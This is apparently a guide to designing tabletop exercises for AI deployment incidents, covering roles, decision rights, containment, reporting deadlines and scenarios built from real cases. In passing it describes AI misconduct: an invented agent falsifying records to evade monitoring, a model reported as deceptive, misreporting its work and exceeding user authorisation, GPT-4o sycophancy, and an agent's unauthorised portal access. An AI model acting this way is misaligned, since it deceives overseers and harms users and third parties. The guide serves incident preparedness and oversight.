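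The engineers should also have to show that the earlier version has a valid approval. A rollback gives customers a different model, which may have its own conditions. If the current misuse filter doesn't work with that model, even a technically successful rollback would break the condition the company was trying to restore.

### How much technical detail to include

The Australian guide's advice to avoid technical detail suits a goal such as identifying who is allowed to act, because a long argument about model architecture would use up the time. It doesn't suit the goal of explaining what a test result does not show, because participants can't explain the limits of a red-team report without knowing what the red team did.

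The middle course is to include the facts about the test and leave out most of the explanation of the model. A one-page summary can cover which version the evaluators tested, which tools it could use, which safeguards were on, how many attempts they made, what counted as a success, and the result. A release manager can follow this without knowing how the model was trained. She should get the page in advance so that the session doesn't begin with silent reading. NIST suggests sending participants' guides about a week ahead, since people forget what they read much earlier and may not have time to read anything that arrives later. Facilitators can still withhold the scenario until the day of the exercise.

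Organisers should decide whether the page also lists what the evaluators left untested. The list helps beginners but gives away the answer to the second goal. Organisers could include it in a team's first session and remove it from the next, so that participants have to notice the missing plug-in themselves. In a test of the plan, the organiser should use whatever summary the company normally gives its release authority. If that summary says only "no successful attacks", the organiser has already found a problem to fix.

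A technical adviser can answer questions that one page can't. The adviser should be an evaluator who knows the tests and isn't playing a role, and should explain what the testers did and what terms mean, but not say what the company should do. If a participant asks whether the model could run programs during the test, the adviser answers "no". If she asks whether the plug-in is safe, the adviser returns the question to the group. Without this limit, people will tend to defer to the expert, and the release authority will get practice at agreeing with an evaluator rather than reading evidence.

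When the group goes off on a technical tangent, the facilitator can then ask which release condition it affects. If someone points out that the plug-in can run code and nobody tested that, the point affects the filter condition and deserves as much time as the group needs. A debate about whether a newer training method would have prevented the problem affects none of the conditions, so it can wait until after the session.

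## Assigning roles and decision rights

When a released model starts causing problems, the people who notice first often can't withdraw it, and the person who can may not have seen the alert. A release exercise should reproduce this separation by giving each player a one-page role card that states what they know at the start, what they are allowed to decide and what pressure they are under.

### The cast

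The cards below are suggestions based on the coding-assistant case. If a company's rules already assign a power to someone, the card should follow those rules.

| Role | Knows at the start | May decide | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release authority | A one-page test summary and the approval she signed | Whether to approve, restrict, withdraw or re-release | Lost revenue if she acts, blame for any harm if she doesn't |
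| Safety or governance lead | The full approval record and every release condition | Whether a condition is in doubt, and what to recommend | A reputation for always saying no |
| Evaluation lead | The full test reports, including what nobody tested | Which tests to run next | Colleagues want an answer before the tests finish |
| Monitoring lead | Alerts and logs from the products the team can see | Whether to ban accounts and open an incident | Too many alerts, most of them false |
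| Product lead | Which products and partners use the model | Whether to switch off a minor feature | Sales targets and promises to partners |
| Security | Signs of intrusion or stolen passwords | Whether to isolate systems and cancel access keys | Stopping an attack before anyone understands it |
| Legal | Contracts and reporting deadlines | Whether the law requires a report | Deadlines that run while the facts are unclear |
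| Communications | Questions from journalists and customers | How to word a statement | A reporter who will publish within the hour |
| Board or trust member | The last briefing from management | Only what the company's rules allow | Dependence on management's account |
| Outside evaluator | Her own results, and whatever the company has shown her | What to conclude | Needing continued access to a company she may criticise |
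| Regulator | Public documents and the company's filings | What to ask for, and what the law allows | Politicians who want quick action |
| Customer or affected user | What happened to him | Whether to complain, leave or go public | Work that depends on the product |

If the role cards leave out commercial pressure, most players will probably vote to withdraw the model, because withdrawal has no real consequences in a simulation. The product lead's card might include the fact that the partner brings in 8% of the assistant's revenue and will decide on Friday whether to renew. It shouldn't tell him to care only about money, because he would then play a villain and the other players would practice ignoring him.

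Outside evaluators vary greatly in how much they know. One who tested the model before launch may have little beyond her own results. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, and he wants companies to give them "employee-like access". Someone with that access might have read the approval record and the alerts as well as the tests, and could know more than the release authority. The organiser has to choose which kind of evaluator the scenario contains before writing the evaluator's card.

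The regulator's powers depend on the country and the date. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes Amodei's proposal for a law that would let regulators block commercial releases and even internal training. An exercise set in the present shouldn't give a regulator those powers unless a law already in force does.

### People outside play

The facilitator runs the discussion and the observers score it, so none of them should also play a role. A note-taker writes down who told whom what, who decided what, and when. Taking accurate notes while also judging the decisions is hard, though in a small session one observer may have to do both.

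Players will also want to phone people who aren't in the room, such as the partner's engineer or the cloud provider. A team of one or two people, often called a simulation cell, answers for all of them. The team needs a fact sheet because every answer becomes part of the scenario. For example, if a player asks the partner whether the plug-in sends its output through the misuse filter and the person answering guesses "yes", the approval condition appears to hold and the rest of the scenario no longer makes sense. Saying "I'll find out and call you back" is safer than guessing, and real contacts often say the same.

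The team should answer using only what the person it is playing would know. For example, a customer can describe the code he received but not what the red team tested. The team should also log its calls, so that participants in the debrief can separate what players found out from what they assumed.

### Who may recommend, approve, veto or stop

The phrase "signs off on releases" on the safety lead's role card could mean several things. She may only be able to recommend, in which case the decision-maker can reject her advice. Her approval may be required before a release can go ahead. She may have a veto, which lets her block a release that somebody else has approved. Or she may have an emergency stop, which lets her take a model or feature offline at once and explain afterwards.

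Asking what happens if the holder is asleep helps tell these powers apart. A release that needs her approval waits until morning, but one she can only veto goes ahead. If she is the only person with the emergency stop, a harmful product keeps running all night, so she needs a deputy on call who can also use it.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft and criticise the risk report |
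| Approve | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in one case also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Veto or reverse | The board may reverse a decision | No separate veto over releases, but the board and Trust can withhold approval where the policy requires it |
| Emergency stop | No named holder, but a fast track for urgent cases | No named holder in the policy's governance section |

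The OpenAI column follows the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, so an organiser there should check for newer rules.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. After reading the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, it can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose alternatives. The chief executive or a designated person makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Management can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so a player in this role advises the people who decide whether to reappoint her.

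The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review management's decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. In a fast-moving incident, the power to reverse a decision is weaker than a veto because the model may already be in use by the time the board meets. OpenAI also gives the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes, so an incident affecting European users could involve a second board.

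The advisory group makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. The framework can apply again to an existing model if a significant change in how the company deploys it makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". The partner's plug-in might well be such a change. But management makes "all final decisions" about deployment, so players could reasonably ask whether managers may leave the plug-in running while the group decides. The organiser should settle this beforehand or record it as a gap in the rules.

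Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The approval procedure has no rule for a disagreement between them, so a disagreement would make a good inject. The officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. If Anthropic had released the coding assistant, the officer might have reviewed the plug-in's contract, and the record of that review would belong in the evidence file.

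The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of independent trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors. The Trust and the board usually learn of a risk report after it has been approved, so an exercise in which a trustee votes on every withdrawal would rehearse the wrong procedure.

The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that a model adds relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's rules require both the board and the Trust to approve the risk report. A rival model like the one in the FlowGPT scenario could lead players to make this argument, and relying on it could change whose approval they need.

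The Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic (2026) lists both powers as additions in version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April, so players using a copy from March would miss them. Because the company asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, a simulated reviewer who delivers a full verdict the same afternoon would give players help they shouldn't expect in a real incident.

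Neither company's published arrangements identify one person who can switch off a live product alone at night. Under OpenAI's fast track, the advisory group's chair coordinates with management, so someone in management must still be reachable. Internal incident plans may well be more specific.

Even if a company has promised to pause, an on-call engineer would still need to know whose order to follow. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Some pauses leave time for discussion. Late in 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to meet stricter standards, and Mathur reports that, according to Amodei, no incident had prompted the delay.

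An exercise should therefore assign the emergency stop to one role and put the limits of that power on the role's card. For example, the monitoring lead might be allowed to switch off any one plug-in for four hours without asking, after which the release authority must confirm the stop or lift it. The card also has to cover what happens if the release authority doesn't reply. The plug-in should probably stay off, because otherwise an executive on a long flight could restore it just by being out of reach. A false alarm would then interrupt the partner's service for more than four hours, which is a good reason to limit the power to one plug-in.

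### Casting the roles

People who play their own jobs practise decisions they might really face, using documents they should already know. Having them do so is also the only good way to test the company's plan, because someone new to the job may miss something the usual jobholder would catch. But people also bring their loyalties. An evaluation lead whose team wrote the red-team report may defend it when she should point out what it left untested.

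Swapping jobs teaches people the limits of their colleagues' evidence. A release manager who plays the monitoring lead and receives nine alerts in ten minutes, eight of them false, will probably understand better why the real monitoring team doesn't escalate everything. But she gets no practice at deciding on a release, and organizers learn little from her mistakes about how the monitoring team would perform. Swaps are therefore better suited to a short early session than to a test of the plan.

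Organisers also have to decide whether senior staff should attend or send a deputy. If the release authority attends, the right person gets the practice and can settle questions about her own powers on the spot. However, her time is scarce, and others may wait to hear her opinion before giving theirs. A deputy is easier to free up and may be the person on call when a real incident happens. Using a deputy can also be realistic, since OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive designate someone to decide.

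A stand-in has to guess what the release authority would decide. A deputy who says "she'd accept that risk" may be stating a policy the company doesn't have. The note-taker should mark every such guess, and the organiser should check them with the release authority soon after the exercise.

A compromise that takes less of the release authority's time is for her to join for the last half hour, read the group's written recommendation, question it and decide. This resembles how OpenAI's management receives advice. It gives her practice at questioning a recommendation, but she misses the earlier period when the evidence was weak and kept changing.

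### Shared or split information

If everyone reads the whole evidence file, the exercise mainly trains people to weigh evidence. If players receive only what their jobs would give them, they also have to work out whom to ask and what to pass on. In the coding-assistant case, the organiser could divide the facts like this:

- The evaluation lead knows that the red team tested only the chat version, without tools.
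- The governance lead knows that the approval requires the filter in every product.
- The monitoring lead knows that several accounts are getting attack code through the plug-in.
- The product lead knows that the partner built its own connection to the model, and that nobody has checked whether it passes through the filter.

No one on this list can see the whole problem alone, and without the product lead the others won't know where to look for the cause. Giving each participant different information therefore suits most multi-turn role-plays.

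Preparation takes more work because the organiser has to write a separate packet for each player and check that every necessary fact is in at least one of them. Even then, the group may miss a fact. If nobody asks the product lead about the connection, the group could spend an hour on the wrong explanation. The facilitator can set a deadline of, say, twenty minutes, after which the partner's engineer phones with the missing fact. The observer records that the group needed the call.

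Giving players different information can also make a bad decision harder to interpret, because the group may have failed either to share the facts or to weigh them. If the note-taker records when each fact reached the release authority, observers can tell which happened. Organisers shouldn't hide anything that staff could normally look up, such as an approval record that everyone at the company can open. A team new to these exercises might start with a shared file and move to separate packets in its second session.

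### A cast of five

A small group is easier to schedule and much easier to follow, because five players can hold only ten different one-to-one conversations, while twelve can hold 66. The five players to keep are the release authority; the governance lead, who brings the approval record; the evaluation lead, who brings the test reports; the monitoring lead, who brings the alerts; and the product lead, who knows where customers are using the model and has reasons to keep it available.

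These players or the simulation cell can take on the other jobs. The governance lead takes over legal deadlines, the monitoring lead takes over security, and the product lead handles communications. The simulation cell, which may just be the facilitator with a phone, plays the roles of the board or trust member, the outside evaluator, the regulator and the customer. An observer still watches without taking part.

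If the facilitator must be one of the five, the product lead is the role to drop. The monitoring lead's packet then includes the list of products and partners, and the facilitator calls as an angry partner to replace some of the commercial pressure the product lead would have applied.

Whoever plays the release authority shouldn't also play the evaluation lead, because then nobody would have to explain a test to someone who hadn't run it. She also shouldn't play the governance lead, who may have to tell the release authority that a condition she approved has failed. If one person does two of these jobs at work, as in a very small company, she should play both, with a card for each, and say aloud which job she is doing each time she makes a decision.

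## Choosing the decision points

A decision point is a moment in an exercise when play stops until somebody chooses what to do. An incident involving a released model can contain six of them, from approving the release to resuming the service. Designers should keep them in chronological order because each choice affects what players can do later. For example, if the team approves the coding assistant without requiring logs from partners' plug-ins, it will have little to investigate when the first complaint arrives.

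The approach comes from *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They adapted cybersecurity incident response to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release, a subject on which they found very little public work at the time. A "deployment correction" is any restriction a developer places on a model already in use. The researchers call their framework a tentative blueprint and illustrate it with three invented cases, so it should be read as a well-organised but untested proposal.

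Later work has mostly built around it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that corrections depend on continuous logging and on thresholds for when to make them. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, focus more on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They want developers to commit in advance to what they will do when a model reaches dangerous capabilities.

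### Approving a release on incomplete evidence

The release authority can approve the release, approve a narrower one, wait for a particular test, or refuse. Suppose the evaluators have tested the coding assistant only in chat, the product lead wants to open it to partners as well, and testing it with tools would take another week.

She should ask what she would do with each possible test result. If she would open the product to partners whatever the result, there is no point in waiting a week for it. If a bad result would stop her, she can weigh the value of finding out against the lost revenue and the chance that a partner goes elsewhere. If the product turns out to be safe, her caution was a false alarm that caused those losses. Releasing it only to chat users would avoid most of them.

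O'Brien and colleagues point out that some risks appear only in use, such as unexpected kinds of misuse or bad interactions with other systems, so delaying a release can't make the evidence complete. Besides the test reports and a list of what nobody tested, the person deciding on the release needs to know, for each release condition, who would notice if it failed.

Some release decisions are hard to recognise. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour after a long period of safe use. AI agents that used to hit the limit a few minutes into each hour can now keep running, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. A designer could open an exercise with an account manager requesting a similar increase, and see whether anyone asks if the original approval assumed the old limit.

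### Deciding whether a first signal is an incident

Players can close the alert, investigate until a fixed time, or declare an incident. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish real incidents from false alarms and from "benign positives", which are real activity that the company has approved, such as a security test. In the coding-assistant case, the suspicious accounts might belong to a contractor the evaluators hired, so players need to find out whether any authorised test is running. They also need to find out how many accounts are involved and whether the evaluators can reproduce the output.

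False alarms take up staff time, and frequent ones make people stop taking alerts seriously. Waiting lets the harm continue, and the company may lose evidence if its systems overwrite old logs. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a forum post presented as an early-stage proposal, recommends saving the logs, the model version and the full sequence of prompts before anyone settles on an explanation. This takes so little effort that the company can do it before declaring an incident.

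A threshold set in advance can prevent some arguments, but players should check what it measures. In another of the paper's cases, a model starts giving unrelated answers to about 15% of requests. The service shuts down automatically for most customers when they mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. People see only about a tenth of the faulty answers, because software uses the rest. If the 3% is a share of all responses, customers could mark at most 1.5%, and the shutdown would not begin until about 30% of answers were faulty, even if everyone who saw a faulty answer complained. If it is a share of the answers that people see, the shutdown would begin almost at once.

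Players should also say which plan they are following. OpenAI, for example, has a separate response plan for cybersecurity incidents, and the coding assistant's attack code could plausibly fall under either plan.

### Choosing containment

Containment limits the spread of harm, while remediation fixes its cause, which can take much longer. Players usually have to choose a containment option before they know the cause. The options below are listed roughly from mild to severe.

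| Option | In the coding-assistant case | What it may not stop | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Staff review every suspicious plug-in session | Attack code still reaches users | Staff time and some loss of privacy |
| Blocking a use | The plug-in can no longer run programs | Users ask for attack code in another product | One partner's customers lose a feature |
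| Limiting users | Only customers the company has vetted keep access | Attackers steal a vetted account | Legitimate customers lose access |
| Rollback | Everyone gets the previous version | The previous version has the same flaw | Worse answers and broken integrations |
| Withdrawal | Nobody can use the assistant | Users keep the code they already have | Every customer loses the service |

O'Brien and colleagues group the options differently, into limits on users, frequency of access, capabilities and uses, plus full shutdown. Limits on frequency are worth including in some scenarios. They can slow down someone mass-producing misinformation, but they do little when a single answer, such as the design for a pathogen, is enough to cause harm. Developers can also combine options, for instance by restricting access for everyone except emergency services.

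Players need evidence of where the fault lies, how quickly harm could spread, and who depends on the product, so that they can compare the cost of acting with the cost of waiting. Suppose that switching off the plug-in for four hours costs $20,000, and that leaving it on could allow an attack costing $1 million. If switching it off would prevent the attack, it is worth doing when the chance of an attack is above 2%, because 2% of $1 million is $20,000. Withdrawing the whole assistant for the same four hours might cost $500,000, so it would be worth doing only if the chance were above 50%, and it would be unnecessary if the plug-in is the only problem. These figures are invented, and real harm to outsiders is hard to price, but the comparison shows why weak evidence can justify a cheap, reversible step.

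A milder option can fail for reasons that players miss. In the paper's second case, users of a leaked model learn to defeat another company's filters. That company considers keeping the service open to vetted customers, but removes all access after realising that the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts. In the third case, the developer refuses to replace a deceptive model with an earlier version until it knows whether the earlier version could behave the same way.

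Withdrawing a model causes more disruption as people come to depend on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses relied on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to act once a model runs inside many other products, and note that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths. They advise developers to agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers beforehand, such as an older model or human operators. In a scenario set a year after release, players would have to find out whether anyone had arranged these fallbacks.

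### When anyone can download the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. When customers use a model through the developer's servers, every request passes through a system that the developer can monitor, filter or switch off. When someone runs a downloaded copy on other hardware, the developer can't see their requests, cut off their access or force a rollback, and the user can remove any filter that came with the file. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their framework because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for them.

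The developer can still stop distributing the file, ask hosting sites to remove it, publish a warning and offer a safer version. These steps mainly affect people willing to cooperate, and nobody can recall the copies others have already made. RAND Europe's players faced this problem when the open-weight rival appeared.

The approval is therefore the last point at which the developer has much control. A company that waits can still release the weights later, but it can't take them back after release. Delay keeps outside researchers and small companies from using the model, but the release authority should still demand stronger evidence than she would for a service she can switch off. She could also offer the model through the company's own servers first and publish the weights later. A designer can show the loss of control by running the same incident twice and crossing out most of the containment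 table the second time, when the weights are public. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect, even if the company had never planned to publish them.

### Deciding whom to tell, and when

Players may need to tell customers, partners, regulators, other developers and the public about the incident, and these groups need different information. O'Brien and colleagues would contact safety-critical customers first. Xiyue suggests telling the public whether access has been paused and when to expect the next update, while giving exploit details only to people who need them for the response. If players wait too long, people keep relying on a faulty product, but disclosing too much can help copycats.

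The law settles part of this decision by setting deadlines. Those for California and New York come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text of the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), part of the RAISE Act. Zhang and colleagues and *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, give the two shortest EU deadlines.

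| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Discovering a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it has | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
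| California and New York, urgent cases | 24 hours | Discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, other limits for other harms | Under the code, becoming aware that the model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

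The two states define a critical safety incident in the same four ways. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with the weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A few accounts getting attack code from the coding assistant would probably not qualify, so players may be right to decide that no state report is due yet, as long as they can say what would change that.

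The EU rules work differently. The code is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues explain that developers who don't sign it must show compliance with the Act another way. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that reporting covers a model "reasonably suspected" of causing a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, so a developer can't wait for proof. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that the code's safety chapter applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models and not to AI systems. The partner who built the plug-in would therefore have to check its duties elsewhere.

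This example uses an invented incident set in March 2027. The developer offers its model in both states and the EU, has signed the code, and trained the model with enough computing power for every rule to apply.

| Time | What happens | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 09:00 | A European power company permanently loses part of its network | None, because the developer knows nothing about it |
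| Tuesday, 10:00 | The power company sends logs showing that an agent running on the model caused the damage | The EU's two days begin, so the report is due on Thursday |
| Wednesday, 14:00 | Engineers find that the agent falsified its records to deceive the developer's monitoring | New York's 72 hours probably begin and end on Saturday at 14:00 |
| Friday, 16:00 | The company's incident committee declares a critical safety incident | California's 15 days have begun by now, if not on Wednesday |
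| Friday, 18:00 | Engineers learn that the agent can still switch off a New York hospital's backup power | The 24-hour limit begins and ends on Saturday at 18:00 |

If the company waits for its committee before telling anyone, it misses the EU deadline by a day and uses up 50 of New York's 72 hours. The company could argue that it has until Monday in New York because the committee's decision is also a determination under the state's law, but relying on that would be risky because the engineers already had strong evidence on Wednesday. California's definitions don't explain what counts as "discovering" an incident. The report there is due on 18 March if discovery happened on Wednesday, or 20 March if it happened on Friday. A cautious lawyer would use the earlier date.

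An early report to a regulator usually has milder consequences than an early public statement. Both states let developers amend their reports and exempt the reports from public-records laws, and under the EU code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation.

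Players should have the exact clauses in front of them, because summaries leave out important details. In *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online copy of the EU code, Zacherl (2025) tells readers to treat the official PDF as authoritative. An organiser should copy the clauses from the official texts and ask a lawyer to check the expected answers before the session.

### Judging whether the original approval still stands

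Banning the accounts still leaves the filter condition unmet, and a filter that missed one plug-in may miss others. The release authority can leave the approval unchanged, change its conditions, suspend it until somebody runs a particular test, or revoke it.

The person who signed the release approval needs the approval record and a list of every product that relies on the same assumption. Players should say whether each condition of the approval held, failed or is still unknown, then ask whether she would have signed if she had known this at the time.

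If she waits, the other plug-ins keep running under an approval that nobody has checked. If she reopens a sound approval, evaluators repeat work and product teams lose time. After a few such cases, colleagues may hesitate to raise doubts. She can reduce these problems by reopening only the condition in question.

A rule in OpenAI's governance framework would make a good inject. The company considers a six-monthly update to a model's report unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A product lead might cite this rule to avoid any review after an incident, but the exemption covers only the routine six-monthly decision, not the reassessment that a serious incident can trigger.

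### Resuming or releasing again

The company can restore the full service, restore it in stages, keep some restrictions, or retire the product. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for redeploying a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, with tests that ideally involve outsiders. They also warn that a repair can create new problems. For the coding assistant, the evaluators should repeat the failed case in the plug-in, with tools, since another good result in chat would be little evidence of whether the repair worked.

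A small staged return provides little evidence that a rare fault has been fixed. Suppose the fault used to appear in one in every 10,000 sessions, and the company reopens the plug-in for 1,000 sessions. Even if the repair did nothing, there is about a 90% chance that the fault won't appear (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). The release authority should therefore ask how many sessions the trial will include before she accepts a week without the fault as evidence that the repair worked.

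Waiting longer hurts customers, who may be using a worse fallback, and it is a false alarm if the repair already works. The company may also owe refunds under contracts that promise minimum service. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing exceptions into those contracts, so that a developer isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model. The players should receive the contract with their other documents, because they won't feel this pressure without it.

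Restarting can require more people's agreement than stopping did. After AstraZeneca paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials over a safety concern, it could restart one of them only with the agreement of regulators in five countries, including Brazil, Japan and the UK. An AI developer may not need any regulator's permission to resume, but players should find out whose approval their own rules require before they promise customers a restart date.

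### Writing a decision point

"The monitoring lead reports suspicious activity. What do you do?" is a weak decision point, because the group can talk for twenty minutes and agree to keep an eye on it. A better version names the person who must choose, sets a deadline and says what happens if she doesn't:

> It is 16:10. The evaluators have reproduced the attack code in the plug-in once. By 16:30, the release authority must decide whether to keep the plug-in running with staff reviewing each session, stop it from running programs, or switch it off. If she does nothing, it keeps running.

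The last sentence matters because delaying is also a decision, and in a real incident the product usually stays on while people talk. Players may propose an option that isn't listed, as long as it is as specific as those that are. If the exercise is a test of the company's plan, the organiser should leave out the list, since choosing from a list is easier than remembering what the company can do.

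The release authority then fills in a short card before the next inject. Xiyue recommends that incident reports separate observations from inferences, state confidence levels and preserve disagreement, and a card can do the same on a small scale:

- **Choice:** what will happen, and when it takes effect.
- **Observed:** the facts she relied on, and the document that contains each one.
- **Inferred:** what she is assuming, and how confident she is.
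- **Objection:** the best argument anyone made against the choice, and who made it.
- **Reversal:** the finding that would change her mind, who could obtain it, and by when.

For the plug-in, she might write that she is stopping it from running programs because the evaluators reproduced the output, and that she is about 70% confident the fault is limited to this partner. She might also note the product lead's objection that one reproduction could be a fluke, and say that she will switch off every partner's plug-in if the evaluators get the same result from a second partner's plug-in by 18:00.

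Before the session, the designer should try each decision point on a few colleagues who won't be playing. If they all choose the same option within a minute, the evidence is probably too clear or one option has too few drawbacks. The designer also has to write what happens after each choice. If players withdraw the assistant early, they must still reach the decisions about the approval and the return to service, so the next inject might be a customer asking when the assistant will be back. A sensible decision should sometimes go unrewarded, but if every choice leads to disaster, players will stop trying to choose well.

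Six decisions at fifteen minutes each take an hour and a half. If there is time for only two, two good choices are whether the first signal is an incident and whether the approval still stands, because a team that handles the first decision well can still forget the second.

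## Building the scenario and evidence file from real incidents

Once designers have chosen the decisions for an exercise, they need documents for participants to argue over. These are hard to invent well, because an author who knows the answer tends to write evidence that points to it. A real incident is a better starting point because the people involved had to decide with incomplete and sometimes misleading evidence.

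Building the scenario and evidence file takes seven steps: pick a decision to practice, choose a documented case that contains it, establish what people knew at each hour, remove hindsight, change identifying details, write the evidence file, and schedule the injects. The decision comes first because a dramatic case can otherwise determine what the exercise is about. A designer who starts from a hacked government website will probably write a session about hacking, even if the release authority most needs practice reopening an approval.

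### A rollback, a late disclosure and a cancelled launch

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and found within days that it had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), most tests before launch had looked good. The model did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed datasets to measure things like maths, coding and personality. In an A/B test, which compares two versions with real users, the small number who tried the update seemed to like it.

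Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't call it sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk.

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone justified holding back the update, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24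 hours. This case suits an exercise about approving a release on incomplete evidence or choosing containment measures.

The Australian case is mainly about whom to tell, and when. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks using software tools, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public spending on medicines. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model was experimental, for internal use only, and lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. The company discovered the incident in August, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face breach, and told the Australian government in September.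 In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better.

No customer was using that model, so there was nothing to withdraw from the market. A designer who wants the exercise to include a release decision could make the internal model a prototype for a product due to launch in two weeks. Players would then have to decide whether to go ahead with the launch, as well as whom to tell.

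In the third case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, before its planned October launch. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports an improvement, in that the model was less likely to stop before finishing a task. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not identify.

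All three articles rely on the same Wall Street Journal report, so a designer should count them as one source. None gives the test scores or the standard the model had to meet. An exercise based on this case needs invented numbers, and the designer should keep a private list of what is invented so that nobody later mistakes it for fact.

A cancelled launch is still worth including. If every scenario starts with a product already doing harm, players never practise refusing a launch beforehand, when the drawbacks of refusing are obvious and the harm is only a possibility. Nobody knows what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in use, so players also can't settle an argument about the decision by pointing to the outcome.

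### Establishing what people knew at each hour

Designers should read the company's own account first, because its staff know which tests they ran and what worried them. But the company chooses what to publish, and its first explanation may be incomplete. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. It didn't mention the testers' unease or the missing evaluation until the longer post on 2 May. A designer working only from the first post would have had almost no conflicting evidence to put in the file.

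Other records can fill gaps. Most of the Medicare timeline below comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The entry for the 1 September meeting comes from Guardian Australia's reporting, as relayed in Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, and the entry for the first technical discussion comes from Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare*.

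| Australian Eastern time, 2026 | What happened | Who knew about the access |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 19 June, about 04:00–05:00 | The agent gets into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By Wednesday 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Some OpenAI staff |
| Tuesday 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive meets Australia's deputy prime minister, and the incident doesn't come up | Some OpenAI staff |
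| Thursday 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | Nobody at the agency has read the email |
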